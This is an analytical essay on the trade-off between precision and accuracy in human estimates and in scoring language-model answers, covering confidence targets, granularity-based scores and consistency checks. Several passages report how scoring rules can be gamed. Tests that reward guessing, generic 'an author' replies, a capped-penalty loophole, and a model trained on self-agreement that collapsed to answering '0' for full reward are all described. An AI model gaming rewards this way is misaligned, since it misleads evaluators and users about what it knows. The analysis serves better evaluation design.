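Lower totals are better, and α is the weight people give to precision. The first term divides the error by the width of the range, because people take the width as a sign of how large an error to expect. Someone who promises to come at "5:00" and arrives at 5:15 seems later than someone who promised "fivish" and arrives at the same time. In the UN example, "140 to 150" is off by 1.4 times its width and "50 to 300" by only 0.06 times its width, but the second range is 25 times as wide. With natural logarithms, the narrow range has the lower total if α is above 0.42.

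The original data are lost, but Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated the experiment with 98 Americans and 20 questions. When the question was how many members the UN had, by then 193, 76% of participants preferred "165 to 185" to "40 to 300". The best-fitting α was 0.49. On every question, at least half of the participants chose the estimate that the formula favored. A simpler rule, which favors whichever range contains the truth, matched at least half of the participants on only 14 of the 20 questions.

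The formula sometimes favors the wider range. Two estimates of Boston's population, "610,000 to 640,000" and "550,000 to 700,000", have the same midpoint, which is 59,000 too low. That error is about twice the width of the first range but only 0.4 times the width of the second, so the second scores better. Preferring a narrow range that misses the true value isn't obviously a mistake, though. The interval score for 80% ranges also ranks "140 to 150" ahead of "50 to 300", giving the first a penalty of 100 points and the second a penalty of 250.

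### Guessing the color of a ball

People usually have to choose an answer before they know the truth. In another experiment, Quillien and colleagues showed people 13 boxes, each holding 12 balls in four colors, and asked them to complete the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be" by clicking on any number of colors. The researchers analyzed responses from 64 people, after excluding 34 who failed an attention check.

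Almost all the guesses (98%) obeyed filtering, meaning they never included one color while leaving out a more common one. Random clicking would have obeyed it 41% of the time. People who cared only about being right would have named all four colors every time, but this was the most common guess only when the colors were equally frequent. When nine of the balls were the same color, almost everyone named that color alone. Quillien reports on the Experimental Philosophy Blog that for a box with six, three, two and one balls of the four colors, about half the participants named one color and half named two.

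Dorst and Mandelkern's formula predicted how often people would make each guess fairly well, with a correlation of 0.93. The best-fitting J was 3.01, but this number is hard to interpret. To get the fit, the researchers also had to exaggerate the differences between the colors' probabilities, so that a 42% chance was treated as 58%. Naming more colors also took more clicks, so some of the apparent preference for specific guesses may have been a preference for less clicking.

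The results were different when people rated guesses instead of making their own. *The logic of guesses* (Quillien and Lucas, 2022) had earlier reported two experiments in which 77 people rated guesses from 1 to 9. Probability alone best described the ratings of 38 of them, who tended to rate guesses that named every color highest. When nine balls were the same color, the average rating was still higher for naming that color (a 75% chance of being right) than for naming three colors (92%). Quillien and colleagues suspect that rating guesses is unnatural, and that some people used probability because it was the only standard they could put into words. These raters might have preferred more specific answers in conversation.

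### Guesses as summaries of probabilities

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas have their own explanation of why people avoid empty guesses. They treat a guess as a compressed report of all the speaker's credences. Someone who hears "red or green" infers that these two colors are likelier than the others but has no reason to rank one above the other. The best guess is the one from which a listener would recover credences closest to the speaker's. If P(i) is the speaker's credence in color i and Q(i) is the listener's, the gap between them is:

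Sum over all colors of P(i) × log₂(P(i)/Q(i))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected loss under the logarithmic score from using the listener's credences instead of the speaker's. The table shows it for a box with five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue, assuming that listeners take each named color to be twice as likely as each unnamed one. This ratio is close to the fitted value. The last column gives Dorst and Mandelkern's value for each guess, using the fitted J and the exaggerated probabilities.

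| Guess | Listener's credences (%) | Divergence (bits) | Dorst and Mandelkern's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 0.080 | 1.33 |
| Red or green | 33, 33, 17, 17 | 0.093 | 1.36 |
| Red, green or yellow | 29, 29, 29, 14 | 0.066 | 1.29 |
| Any of the four | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.175 | 1.00 |

A lower divergence is better, so "red or green" is worse than both the shorter guess and the longer one, because it wrongly implies that green is likelier than yellow. People mostly named one color or three for this box, whereas Dorst and Mandelkern's formula favors two. Quillien and colleagues prove that no value of J makes that formula rank a two-color guess below both the one-color and three-color guesses. Overall, their own model had a correlation of 0.96 with people's guesses, although Dorst and Mandelkern's model was the best fit for more individuals (27, against 15).

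The dip counts against Dorst and Mandelkern's measure of content more than against the idea of a trade-off. Skipper's logarithmic measure allows the dip. For this box, any J between 1.97 and 2.19 puts "red or green" below both "red" and "red, green or yellow".

For numerical ranges, the two kinds of theory almost coincide. Quillien and colleagues suppose that a listener who hears a range infers a bell curve around its midpoint, and rates the range by the height of the curve at the true number. Suppose the listener instead infers a curve with a sharper peak and longer tails, known as a double exponential, with a scale of αw. The negative logarithm of its height at the true number is:

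|t − m|/(αw) + log(w) + a constant

Multiplying this by α gives Yaniv and Foster's formula, apart from the constant. Their trade-off between error and width therefore ranks answers exactly as a logarithmic score would if it were applied to the credences a range conveys.

Even an answer that rules out nothing can convey something about the speaker's credences. In a further experiment, 36 people read someone's guess and judged which of two boxes that person had been looking at. When the guess named all four colors, they strongly favored a box with its balls split 4-4-2-2 among the colors over one split 9-1-1-1. They evidently assumed that the speaker would have given a more specific answer if they could. The inference would fail for a speaker who named all four colors every time.

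### The conjunction fallacy

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. People tended to rate the statement that Linda is a feminist bank teller as more probable than the statement that she is a bank teller. The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

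Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people are rating how good each statement is as a guess. Suppose the question is whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist, which has four complete answers. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. If 80% of bank tellers like Linda are feminists, the longer statement is the better guess for anyone whose J, the value they place on informativeness, is above 2.44. If only 60% are, J has to be above 7.7. Dorst and Mandelkern think that people who rate the longer statement higher often make no mistake, depending on how the experimenter words the question.

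Quillien and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of compression. With a 60% chance that Linda is a feminist and a 5% chance that she is a bank teller, "feminist bank teller" conveys the speaker's credences better than "bank teller". But by the same calculation, "bank teller and not a feminist" also conveys them better than "bank teller", because it draws attention to one improbable case instead of two. That seems wrong, since nothing in the description suggests that Linda is not a feminist. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula produces this second ranking only if J is above 39, so it handles the example better.

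Some evidence fits the guessing explanation. The fallacy becomes much less common when experimenters ask how many of 100 people like Linda are feminist bank tellers. That question is about a number, so a good guess should match the person's estimate of it. But the new wording may just make it easier to see that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers.

People make a related error with categories. When told about Danielle, a creative and introverted woman who enjoys reading, they rate her as more likely to study literature than to study a humanities subject. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes work by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter in which people often predicted the narrower category even when the wider one had a higher expected payoff.

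The conjunction fallacy persists when people bet on the statements. This is a problem for the more charitable version of the explanation, because a bet pays for being right, however specific the statement is. Quillien and colleagues accept that betting more on the conjunction is a mistake, and suggest that people are carrying over a habit that works well in conversation. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with their own rating experiments. About half of the participants rated guesses by probability when asked how good the guesses were, whereas the explanation requires people to rate statements as guesses when asked how probable they are.

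### Ranges that are too narrow

When experimenters ask people for a range that is 95% likely to contain the right number, the range usually contains it about half the time. Yaniv and Foster gave the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked, at a level of precision they felt comfortable with. Another gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error.

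| Request | Ranges containing the truth | Typical error, in widths |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable precision | 55% | 0.70 |
| 95% range | 43% | 1.08 |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 45% | 0.71 |

The median person in the second group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. Making a range even five times as wide would turn an estimate of the US population from "200 to 260 million" into "80 to 380 million". Students told Yaniv and Foster that such estimates would be worthless.

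The usual explanation for these narrow ranges is that people are overconfident or reason poorly about their own uncertainty. Yaniv and Foster think the ranges are narrow partly because people want to be informative, and Dorst and Mandelkern have suggested the same. The way listeners interpret ranges gives this some support. In the experiment with 98 Americans, the best-fitting bell curve had a standard deviation of 0.74 times the width of the range, which means that listeners treated a range as about 50% likely to contain the truth. Speakers who expect this would give ranges that they think are about 50% likely to contain the truth.

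Research on memory also suggests that people adjust their precision deliberately. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people choose how coarse to make an answer to balance accuracy and informativeness. But Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their confidence warranted, even though they could be as coarse as they liked. An answer coarse enough for them to be confident in would have been almost uninformative. The option to answer "don't know" let them avoid both kinds of answer.

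The table above counts against a simple version of this explanation. Asking people for 95% certainty should have moved them toward accuracy, but the second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the others', and the group's errors were larger relative to the width of its ranges. If people do trade accuracy against precision, they seem to do it by habit and hardly adjust to the request.

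Dorst and Mandelkern reply that asking for a range invites people to narrow it, while asking separately for a lower and an upper limit does not. In one comparison, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them directly and 57% when they gave the two limits separately. So the form of the question explains part of the error, but 57% is still well short of 80%. Researchers could test how much of the remaining error comes from wanting to be informative by paying people according to the interval score, which rewards them for giving the range they were asked for.

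### Learning a score from human ratings

Developers of language models often train a scoring model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. Those scores will reflect whatever trade-off the raters make between accuracy and precision. Experiments can measure that trade-off but can't show that it is right. An α of 0.49 describes Americans judging trivia with nothing at stake. A patient asking about a safe dose may have good reason to want a wide range that contains the truth, even if 76% of people would prefer the narrow one.

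Raters who don't know the truth can still see how precise an answer is. Yaniv and Foster point out that this is true of estimates in general, since listeners can reward informativeness at once but accuracy only later, when the facts come in. Wording alone can also make an estimate seem more precise. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider estimates in finer units more precise and have more confidence in them. A score learned from such raters could reward a model for saying "365 days" instead of "one year", whether or not the model has information that precise.

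The way developers collect preferences may matter as much as whom they ask. When Quillien and colleagues fitted Dorst and Mandelkern's formula to the pooled ratings of guesses about colored balls, the best-fitting J was 1, which makes the empty answer the best reply to every question. When they fitted it to guesses that people composed themselves, J was about 3, and the empty answer was no longer best whenever one color clearly dominated.

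## Scoring vague model answers when the truth is known

Developers who have the correct answers to a set of questions can write their own scoring rule instead of copying the trade-off that human raters make. They must specify the question and its levels of detail, choose a measure of content, set a penalty for errors and decide how to score "I don't know". Many tests of language models omit most of these steps and therefore encourage guessing.

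### Tests that reward guessing

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports this test and attributes such answers partly to grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper work this way. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

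Kalai and colleagues propose that each question include a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. In the earlier notation, the reward R is 1 and the penalty W is set so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's probability of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3) and 9 points when it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in the question because the best level of caution depends on the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily does best under a lenient grader, while one that often abstains does best under a harsh grader. Stating the penalty allows one model to do best under both.

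*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same incentive but multiplies every score by 1 − t, so a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t. In practice, results can also depend on how the grader recognizes abstentions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether open models follow stated scoring rules, this accounted for most of the gap between two versions of one model's score (0.273 of 0.309 points).

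Stated confidence targets work well when every answer has the same level of detail, but they don't settle how to score a vague answer like "sometime in autumn". If the grader marks it wrong, the model should either name a day or say nothing. If the grader marks it correct, it earns as much as the exact date, and the model would do even better to reply "some day of the year", which is certain to be correct. Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete. They would like a model to give the most useful answer in which it is at least t confident, but their scoring doesn't reward usefulness. A grader who wants to reward it has to give more credit to more specific answers.

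### What an error should cost

Rules that give more credit for more content can penalize errors in different ways. The table applies four rules to Latif's choice of law school. Content is the share of schools an answer rules out, except in the last row, which uses a logarithmic measure. Levi's scores are shifted so that suspending judgment scores zero.

| Rule | True "Yale" | False "Yale" | False "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" | "One of the four" | Best answer |
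|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel: charge equals content | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford |
| Levi (q = 0.9): specific errors cost less | 0.68 | −0.33 | −0.78 | 0 | Yale or Harvard |
| Dorst and Mandelkern (J = 5): no charge beyond lost credit | 3.34 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yale or Harvard |
| Ellinger and Groh: fixed charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford |

Hempel's pattern makes sense when a precise falsehood does more harm than a vague one. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), a test in which models investigate crimes in a simulated Allentown, Pennsylvania, uses a version of it. More specific identifications earn more credit if correct and lose more if wrong. A Social Security number, for example, is more specific than a name, which several residents may share. For a ranked list of suspects, the score is the best correct claim's credit divided by its rank, minus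 a penalty equal to the sum of each wrong claim's credit divided by its rank. If both claims on a list carry a credit of 1 and only the second is correct, the list scores 1/2 − 1, or −0.5. The total penalty is capped at 1, which leaves a loophole because a model whose top suspect is wrong at full credit can add more names without further penalty.

Levi's pattern is harder to recommend for grading because it penalizes a false "Yale" less than a false "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", even though a user who acts on a false "Yale" gets no benefit from its precision.

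Dorst and Mandelkern give every false guess 0 but the empty answer 1, so their rule need not encourage guessing. But they regard "I don't want to guess" as opting out of the question, so their theory doesn't assign it a value. If a grader gave it 0, any guess with some chance of being right would beat it, as on ordinary tests. If the grader instead treats it like the empty answer and subtracts 1 from every score, "I don't know" gets 0 and every error gets −1, so their rule also has a fixed penalty for errors. With J at about 2.52, a true "Yale" scores 1 point more than no answer, as in the last row, and the best reply is again "Yale, Harvard or Stanford".

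The size of a fixed penalty matters as much as its pattern. Under the rule in the last row, the best answer is "Yale" if the penalty for an error is below about 0.13, "Yale or Harvard" if it is between 0.13 and 0.79, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" if it is between 0.79 and 1.52, and "I don't know" if it is above 1.52.

### A score for dates and places

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, apply a fixed charge to questions about when and where famous people were born and died. Their score is 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong answer and G for a correct one, where G is:

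log(possibilities at the start ÷ possibilities left) ÷ log(possibilities at the start ÷ possibilities left by a complete answer)

This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf, rescaled so that a complete answer gets 1 and an empty one gets 0. For dates, the starting possibilities span 1,000 years, and a complete answer names the day. For places, the starting possibilities are the 1,092 cities in the data. Naming a country leaves 32 cities on average and earns 0.51, while naming a continent earns 0.18.

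Ellinger and Groh fix the levels of detail in advance, so they also have to decide how to classify vague phrases. "The early 1870s" has no exact end, but they count it as a third of a decade and give it a G of 0.45. They can't score answers such as "York or Bath", which fit none of their levels, so applying their rule to "Yale or Harvard" goes beyond how they use it.

If a model has a probability p of being right at some level, its expected score is pG − (1 − p), which equals p(1 + G) − 1. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" only when:

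p > 1/(1 + G)

Suppose a model is fairly sure that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 but less sure of the month and day. The table's middle columns give G and the confidence the rule requires at each level, and the last two give the model's confidence and expected score.

| Answer | G | Confidence required | Model's confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 1879 | 1.00 | 50% | 30% | −0.40 |
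| March 1879 | 0.73 | 58% | 45% | −0.22 |
| 1879 | 0.54 | 65% | 90% | **0.39** |
| The 1870s | 0.36 | 74% | 97% | 0.32 |
| The nineteenth century | 0.18 | 85% | 99% | 0.17 |

The best answer is "1879". An ordinary test that accepts only the full date would reward the model for guessing the day, and a test that gives full credit to any true answer would score "the nineteenth century" as highly as "1879".

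Ellinger and Groh's rule has the same form as Dorst and Mandelkern's, a probability multiplied by a reward for specificity, because its expected score rises and falls with p(1 + G). Giving the day instead of just the year raises 1 + G from 1.54 to 2, so the model should name the day if it is at least 77% confident of the day, given that the year is right.

A model needs more confidence to give a coarser answer, because a wrong century loses as many points as a wrong day and a right century gains far fewer than a right day. Suppose a model is 80% confident that an obscure painter was born in the nineteenth century, 60% confident of the decade and 40% confident of the year. All three answers have negative expected scores, so the model should say that it doesn't know, even though many people who asked would rather hear the century.

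A grader can avoid this by combining Hempel's pattern with a stated confidence target. If a correct answer earns G and a wrong one loses G × t/(1 − t), the confidence required to answer is t at every level of specificity. With t at 75%, the model should give the painter's century, for an expected score of 0.04, and should still give Einstein's year. This rule seems better when a coarse error does little harm. The fixed penalty is better when any false answer would send the user looking in the wrong place.

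Both rules still depend on the initial range of possibilities. If the person were known to have lived within a particular 200-year span, naming the century would only halve the possibilities. The answer's G would fall from 0.18 to 0.06, and the confidence required under the fixed charge would rise to 94%. If the initial span were 10,000 years, 77% would be enough.

The choice of content measure matters too, as it did for birthdays. If content is the share of days ruled out, "the 1870s" already has a content of 0.99, and with a fixed penalty of 1 it would be the best answer about Einstein.

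### Training models to be less specific

Ellinger and Groh didn't train models on this score directly. They asked each model every question 20 times and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 of its replies supported. If the replies named different days in 1879, that answer was "1879". They then trained the model to give that answer straight away, or to say "I don't know" if no answer had the support of 16 replies. The correct answer played no part in choosing this target. Five percent of the training, by weight, used other questions and tested whether the model could pick out a correct answer from 20 wrong ones.

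They trained four open models with 1.2 billion to 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives average scores on people the models had not seen in this training. "Best fixed level" means coarsening all the answers the model gave before this training to one level, such as the year, chosen afterwards to give the highest score.

| Model | Dates: before | Dates: after | Dates: best fixed level | Places: before | Places: after | Places: best fixed level |
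|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2 billion) | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The three smaller models improved on both kinds of question and did at least as well as the best fixed level, though LFM's advantage on dates was negligible. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, as LFM's dates show. Coarsening all its answers to the century made 87% of them correct, compared with 56% after training, but the two sets scored almost the same.

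Gemma's score on dates rose after training, but it would have been nearly twice as high if Ellinger and Groh had instead cut the model's original answers down to the year. Its score on places fell slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. The untrained model did much better on places, scoring 0.33, when asked to be only as precise as it could confidently be.

One likely reason is that Gemma's replies agree with each other even when they are wrong. All 20 put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, but he was born in 1893, and the trained model repeated the error. Only 105 of Gemma's 4,339 training targets for dates and places were "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. When Ellinger and Groh required all 20 replies to agree, the average score of Gemma's date targets rose from 0.26 to 0.36, though the stricter test also left out more questions. They used one threshold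 for all four models and didn't retrain Gemma with a higher one.

Training also affected answers to three further sets of questions of other kinds. On each set, all four models were more likely to have coarsened their answers where the original model had been less confident. The odds of a coarser answer were 11 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence for Qwen on one set, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on another.

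Whether training helped also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If they had scored 0 instead of −1, all four models would have scored lower on places after training than before. Ministral's score would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.11, because it left out many correct details along with the wrong ones.

### Why "an author" won

For questions without fixed levels of detail, such as who wrote a book, Ellinger and Groh compared answers in pairs. A correct answer beat "I don't know", which beat a wrong answer. If both answers were correct, the more specific one won. They then added generic replies to the comparison, such as "It was written by an author" and "She was married to someone", and counted these as correct.

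The generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. Against the trained Qwen, they won 48% of comparisons, lost 33% and tied the rest. The rule ranks replies by correctness first and specificity second, so a reply that can't be wrong wins whenever the model makes a mistake or declines to answer. It loses only when the model is both right and more specific. Every win also counts the same, whether a correct "Voltaire" beats "an author" or "an author" beats a wrong name.

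Giving "an author" a content of zero removes its undeserved credit, but the models still don't score well. The trained Qwen was right on 53% of these questions and wrong on 44%. With a penalty of 1 for each error, its average score would be above zero only if its correct answers had an average G of more than 0.84. The trained Gemma was right on 36% and wrong on 61%, so under that penalty it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The untrained Gemma was right on only 25%, but it declined to answer about half the questions. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the untrained version won, it had abstained and the trained one had answered incorrectly.

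### Longer answers

A biography makes dozens of claims, so a grader who rejects the whole text for one error discards all the other claims too. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split a text into single claims and ask the model how confident it is in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, rates its confidence in those too, and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. If none does, it drops the claim. It then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

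They give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed in a 2023 demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope took the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so almost two decades earlier. Without "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative.

They measure how much content a coarser text retains using essentially the same formula as Ellinger and Groh, but with people in place of days or cities. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has a content of 0.39, and "born in England" has a content of 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the original claim's content, while deleting the claim keeps none.

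Goren and colleagues tested the method on five models and two sets of questions, comparing error rates (the share of claims that were unsupported) at equal amounts of retained content. Averaged over those amounts, the error rate was lower when doubtful claims were replaced than when they were deleted, by 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Human and model raters generally chose the new texts over the originals.

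The method picks the most specific version of the answer that clears a confidence threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest, and doesn't weigh content against error. For Latif, a threshold of 60% would give "Yale or Harvard", and 90% would give only "one of the four". The advantage is that a user can set an acceptable error rate instead of a penalty for errors. Goren and colleagues chose thresholds by checking the model's claims on 30% of the questions, and the error rates on the rest came close to the targets. But a threshold allows no exceptions, so at 90% the model would answer "the 1870s" instead of "1879" if its confidence in the year fell from 91% to 89%.

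Another approach lets the user set the share of claims that should be correct. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write biographies, then deleted the claims it was least confident in until the rest met a given target. They then trained the model on the shortened biographies. The table shows how often the biographies it wrote after training met each target.

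| Share of claims requested to be correct | Original model | Original model, told the target | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Telling the original model the accuracy target didn't help. Training improved the results, but most biographies still missed the target. The trained model met the strictest target, 100%, more often than the looser ones. Since a biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, a user who wanted 90% would have got it more often by asking for 100%.

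A target of this kind doesn't constrain length, so a model can meet it with a single safe sentence. Gong and colleagues therefore also measure informativeness, but they describe it both as the number of supported claims relative to the length of the text and as the total number of claims, correct or not. The second gives a model credit for invented facts. Both count "she was born in Europe" as one claim and "she was born in Vienna on May 3" as one or two, depending on how the grader divides it. Goren and colleagues' measure handles this better because it assigns each claim its own information content.

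### Stakes and agreed levels of detail

All these rules penalize an error by the same amount whatever the answer is used for. A wrong birth year in a quiz and a wrong year in a medical record would both lose 1 point under Ellinger and Groh's score. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between problems, applications and users. Jeffrey made the same point about a vaccine meant for a monkey or a child. Stating the confidence target in the question is a partial solution, because the user can then ask for more confidence when more is at stake.

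A fixed penalty also gives no credit for near misses. A developer could use the interval score instead for dates and other numbers, but when the answer is an author, there is no equally simple way to measure how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

A more basic problem with open-ended answers is that people don't always agree on how specific an answer is. Ellinger and Groh had two annotators compare 200 pairs of answers and decide whether one was more specific, both were equally specific, or the two couldn't be compared. The annotators agreed on 68% of pairs before discussing them. A language model given the same instructions matched their final decisions 74% of the time.

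Simpler measures did worse. On the 162 pairs that the annotators could rank or call equal, an automatic measure designed for this purpose matched their judgments 58% of the time, and counting words matched them 64% of the time. Combining the two raised agreement to 70%. That may be adequate for comparing finished answers, but it would be risky for training, because a model could raise its score by adding words that rule nothing out.

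## Penalizing vague model answers when only consistency can be checked

Rules like Ellinger and Groh's need an answer key, which nobody has for an election ten years away or an unsolved research problem. A developer can still ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. This catches some errors but does not reward the model for being specific.

### Negation and paraphrase checks

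*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns can't change who is winning, yet it changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. When the estimates differed that much, at least one was badly wrong, even if no human could tell which.

They also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for the probabilities of future events, and measured two kinds of inconsistency:

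Negation: |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|

Paraphrase: the largest gap between the probabilities given for different wordings of A

GPT-4 was off by more than 0.2 on 11% of the negation checks and 13% of the paraphrase checks.

Free-form answers have no probabilities to compare, so a grader has to compare what they rule out. Two answers contradict each other if no possibility makes both true. Suppose a model is asked "Where will Latif go to law school?" and answers "Yale." For a paraphrase check, the grader also asks "Which law school will Latif attend?" The model fails if it answers "Harvard or NYU" but passes if it answers "Yale or NYU." For a negation check, the grader separately asks "Will Latif go to Yale?" and "Will Latif go somewhere other than Yale?" The model fails if it answers "yes" to both.

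When two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is false. If answers are paired so that none appears in more than one pair, and 40% of the pairs are contradictory, then at least 20% of the answers are false. But a model's answers can all be consistent with each other and still all be false.

### Why empty answers pass

Suppose a model has no information about Latif and names k of the four schools at random each time it is asked. Two answers contradict each other only if they have no school in common. When k is 1, the second answer matches the first a quarter of the time. When k is 2, there are six possible pairs of schools, and only one avoids both schools in the first answer, so the two answers are compatible five times out of six. When k is 3, any two answers share at least two schools, so they never contradict each other.

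| Schools named | Two answers compatible | Three answers jointly compatible | Two answers identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| 2 | 83% | 47% | 17% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model has equally little information in every row, so the pass rates in the second column depend only on how specific its answers are. Training a model only to avoid contradictions would therefore train it to give vague answers.

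Stricter checks help a little. If the grader asks ten times, answers that each name three schools will together rule out all four 78% of the time. Requiring identical answers also catches most of these three-school answers. But no logical check can catch "one of the four", because that answer is certain to be true and true statements never contradict one another.

Forecasters who give probabilities can also avoid being informative by answering 50% every time. This passes both of Fluri and colleagues' checks above, but it fails some others. A forecaster who gives one event a 50% chance, and a second event a 50% chance if the first happens, should give the two together a 25% chance, not 50%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this rule and nine others in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. But a forecaster could still pass this check by answering 50% to every basic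 question and multiplying to work out the combinations.

### Why a content bonus is not enough

The obvious fix is to reward content as well as consistency. Suppose each answer earns the share of schools it rules out if the two answers are compatible, and nothing if they contradict each other. The table shows how this rule scores several ways of answering, using the original chances for Latif.

| Way of answering | Compatible | Content | Average score | Chance that an answer is true |
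|---|---|---|---|---|
| One school at random | 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 25% |
| Two schools at random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Three schools at random | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Always "one of the four" | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always "Yale" | 100% | 0.75 | **0.75** | 38% |
| Always "NYU" | 100% | 0.75 | **0.75** | 12% |

The empty answer now scores worst, but "NYU" scores as well as "Yale", and would even if Latif had already enrolled at Yale. Adding more consistency checks would not help, because a model could answer every question as if Latif attended NYU, lived in Manhattan and had never visited New Haven. As long as this story could be true, it would pass every check.

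Something similar happened when Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained an open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Late in training, it gave "0" as its final answer to different problems. One asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model's reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams of sugar before it answered "0". Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model answered "0" even though its reasoning contained the correct formula. Both answers earned the full reward because every sample agreed. "0" is also as specific as a number can be, so a content bonus would have raised the score further.

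A consistency check leaves out the probability that the answer is true. Levi's index and Dorst and Mandelkern's formula both include this probability, so both would rate "Yale" above "NYU". If a developer replaces it with a measure of consistency, the two answers receive the same score.

Consistency can still be evidence of accuracy. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them fit together, the forecasts improved only on the checks used for the adjustment and were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues got similarly narrow gains from prompting. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced large negation errors from 11% to 3%, but large paraphrase errors rose from 13% to 17%.

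### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had to exclude an empty answer of the same kind. They wanted to find out what a model had learned about the truth, even when its output was false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and gives the model two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity for each version and estimates the probability that the version is true. Call these probabilities p₊ and p₋. Nobody tells the probe the correct answers. Instead, training minimizes the sum of two terms:

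Consistency: (p₊ + p₋ − 1)²

Confidence: (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term checks that the probabilities the probe assigns to a statement and its negation sum to one. A probe that assigns 50% to every statement passes this check, so Burns and colleagues added the second term to penalize such answers.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
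| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term works like a content bonus and has the same gap. The opposite answers in the last two rows both get a perfect score. The third row also shows that the sum of the two terms is not a proper score, because a probe scores better by outputting certainty even when the evidence supports 70%.

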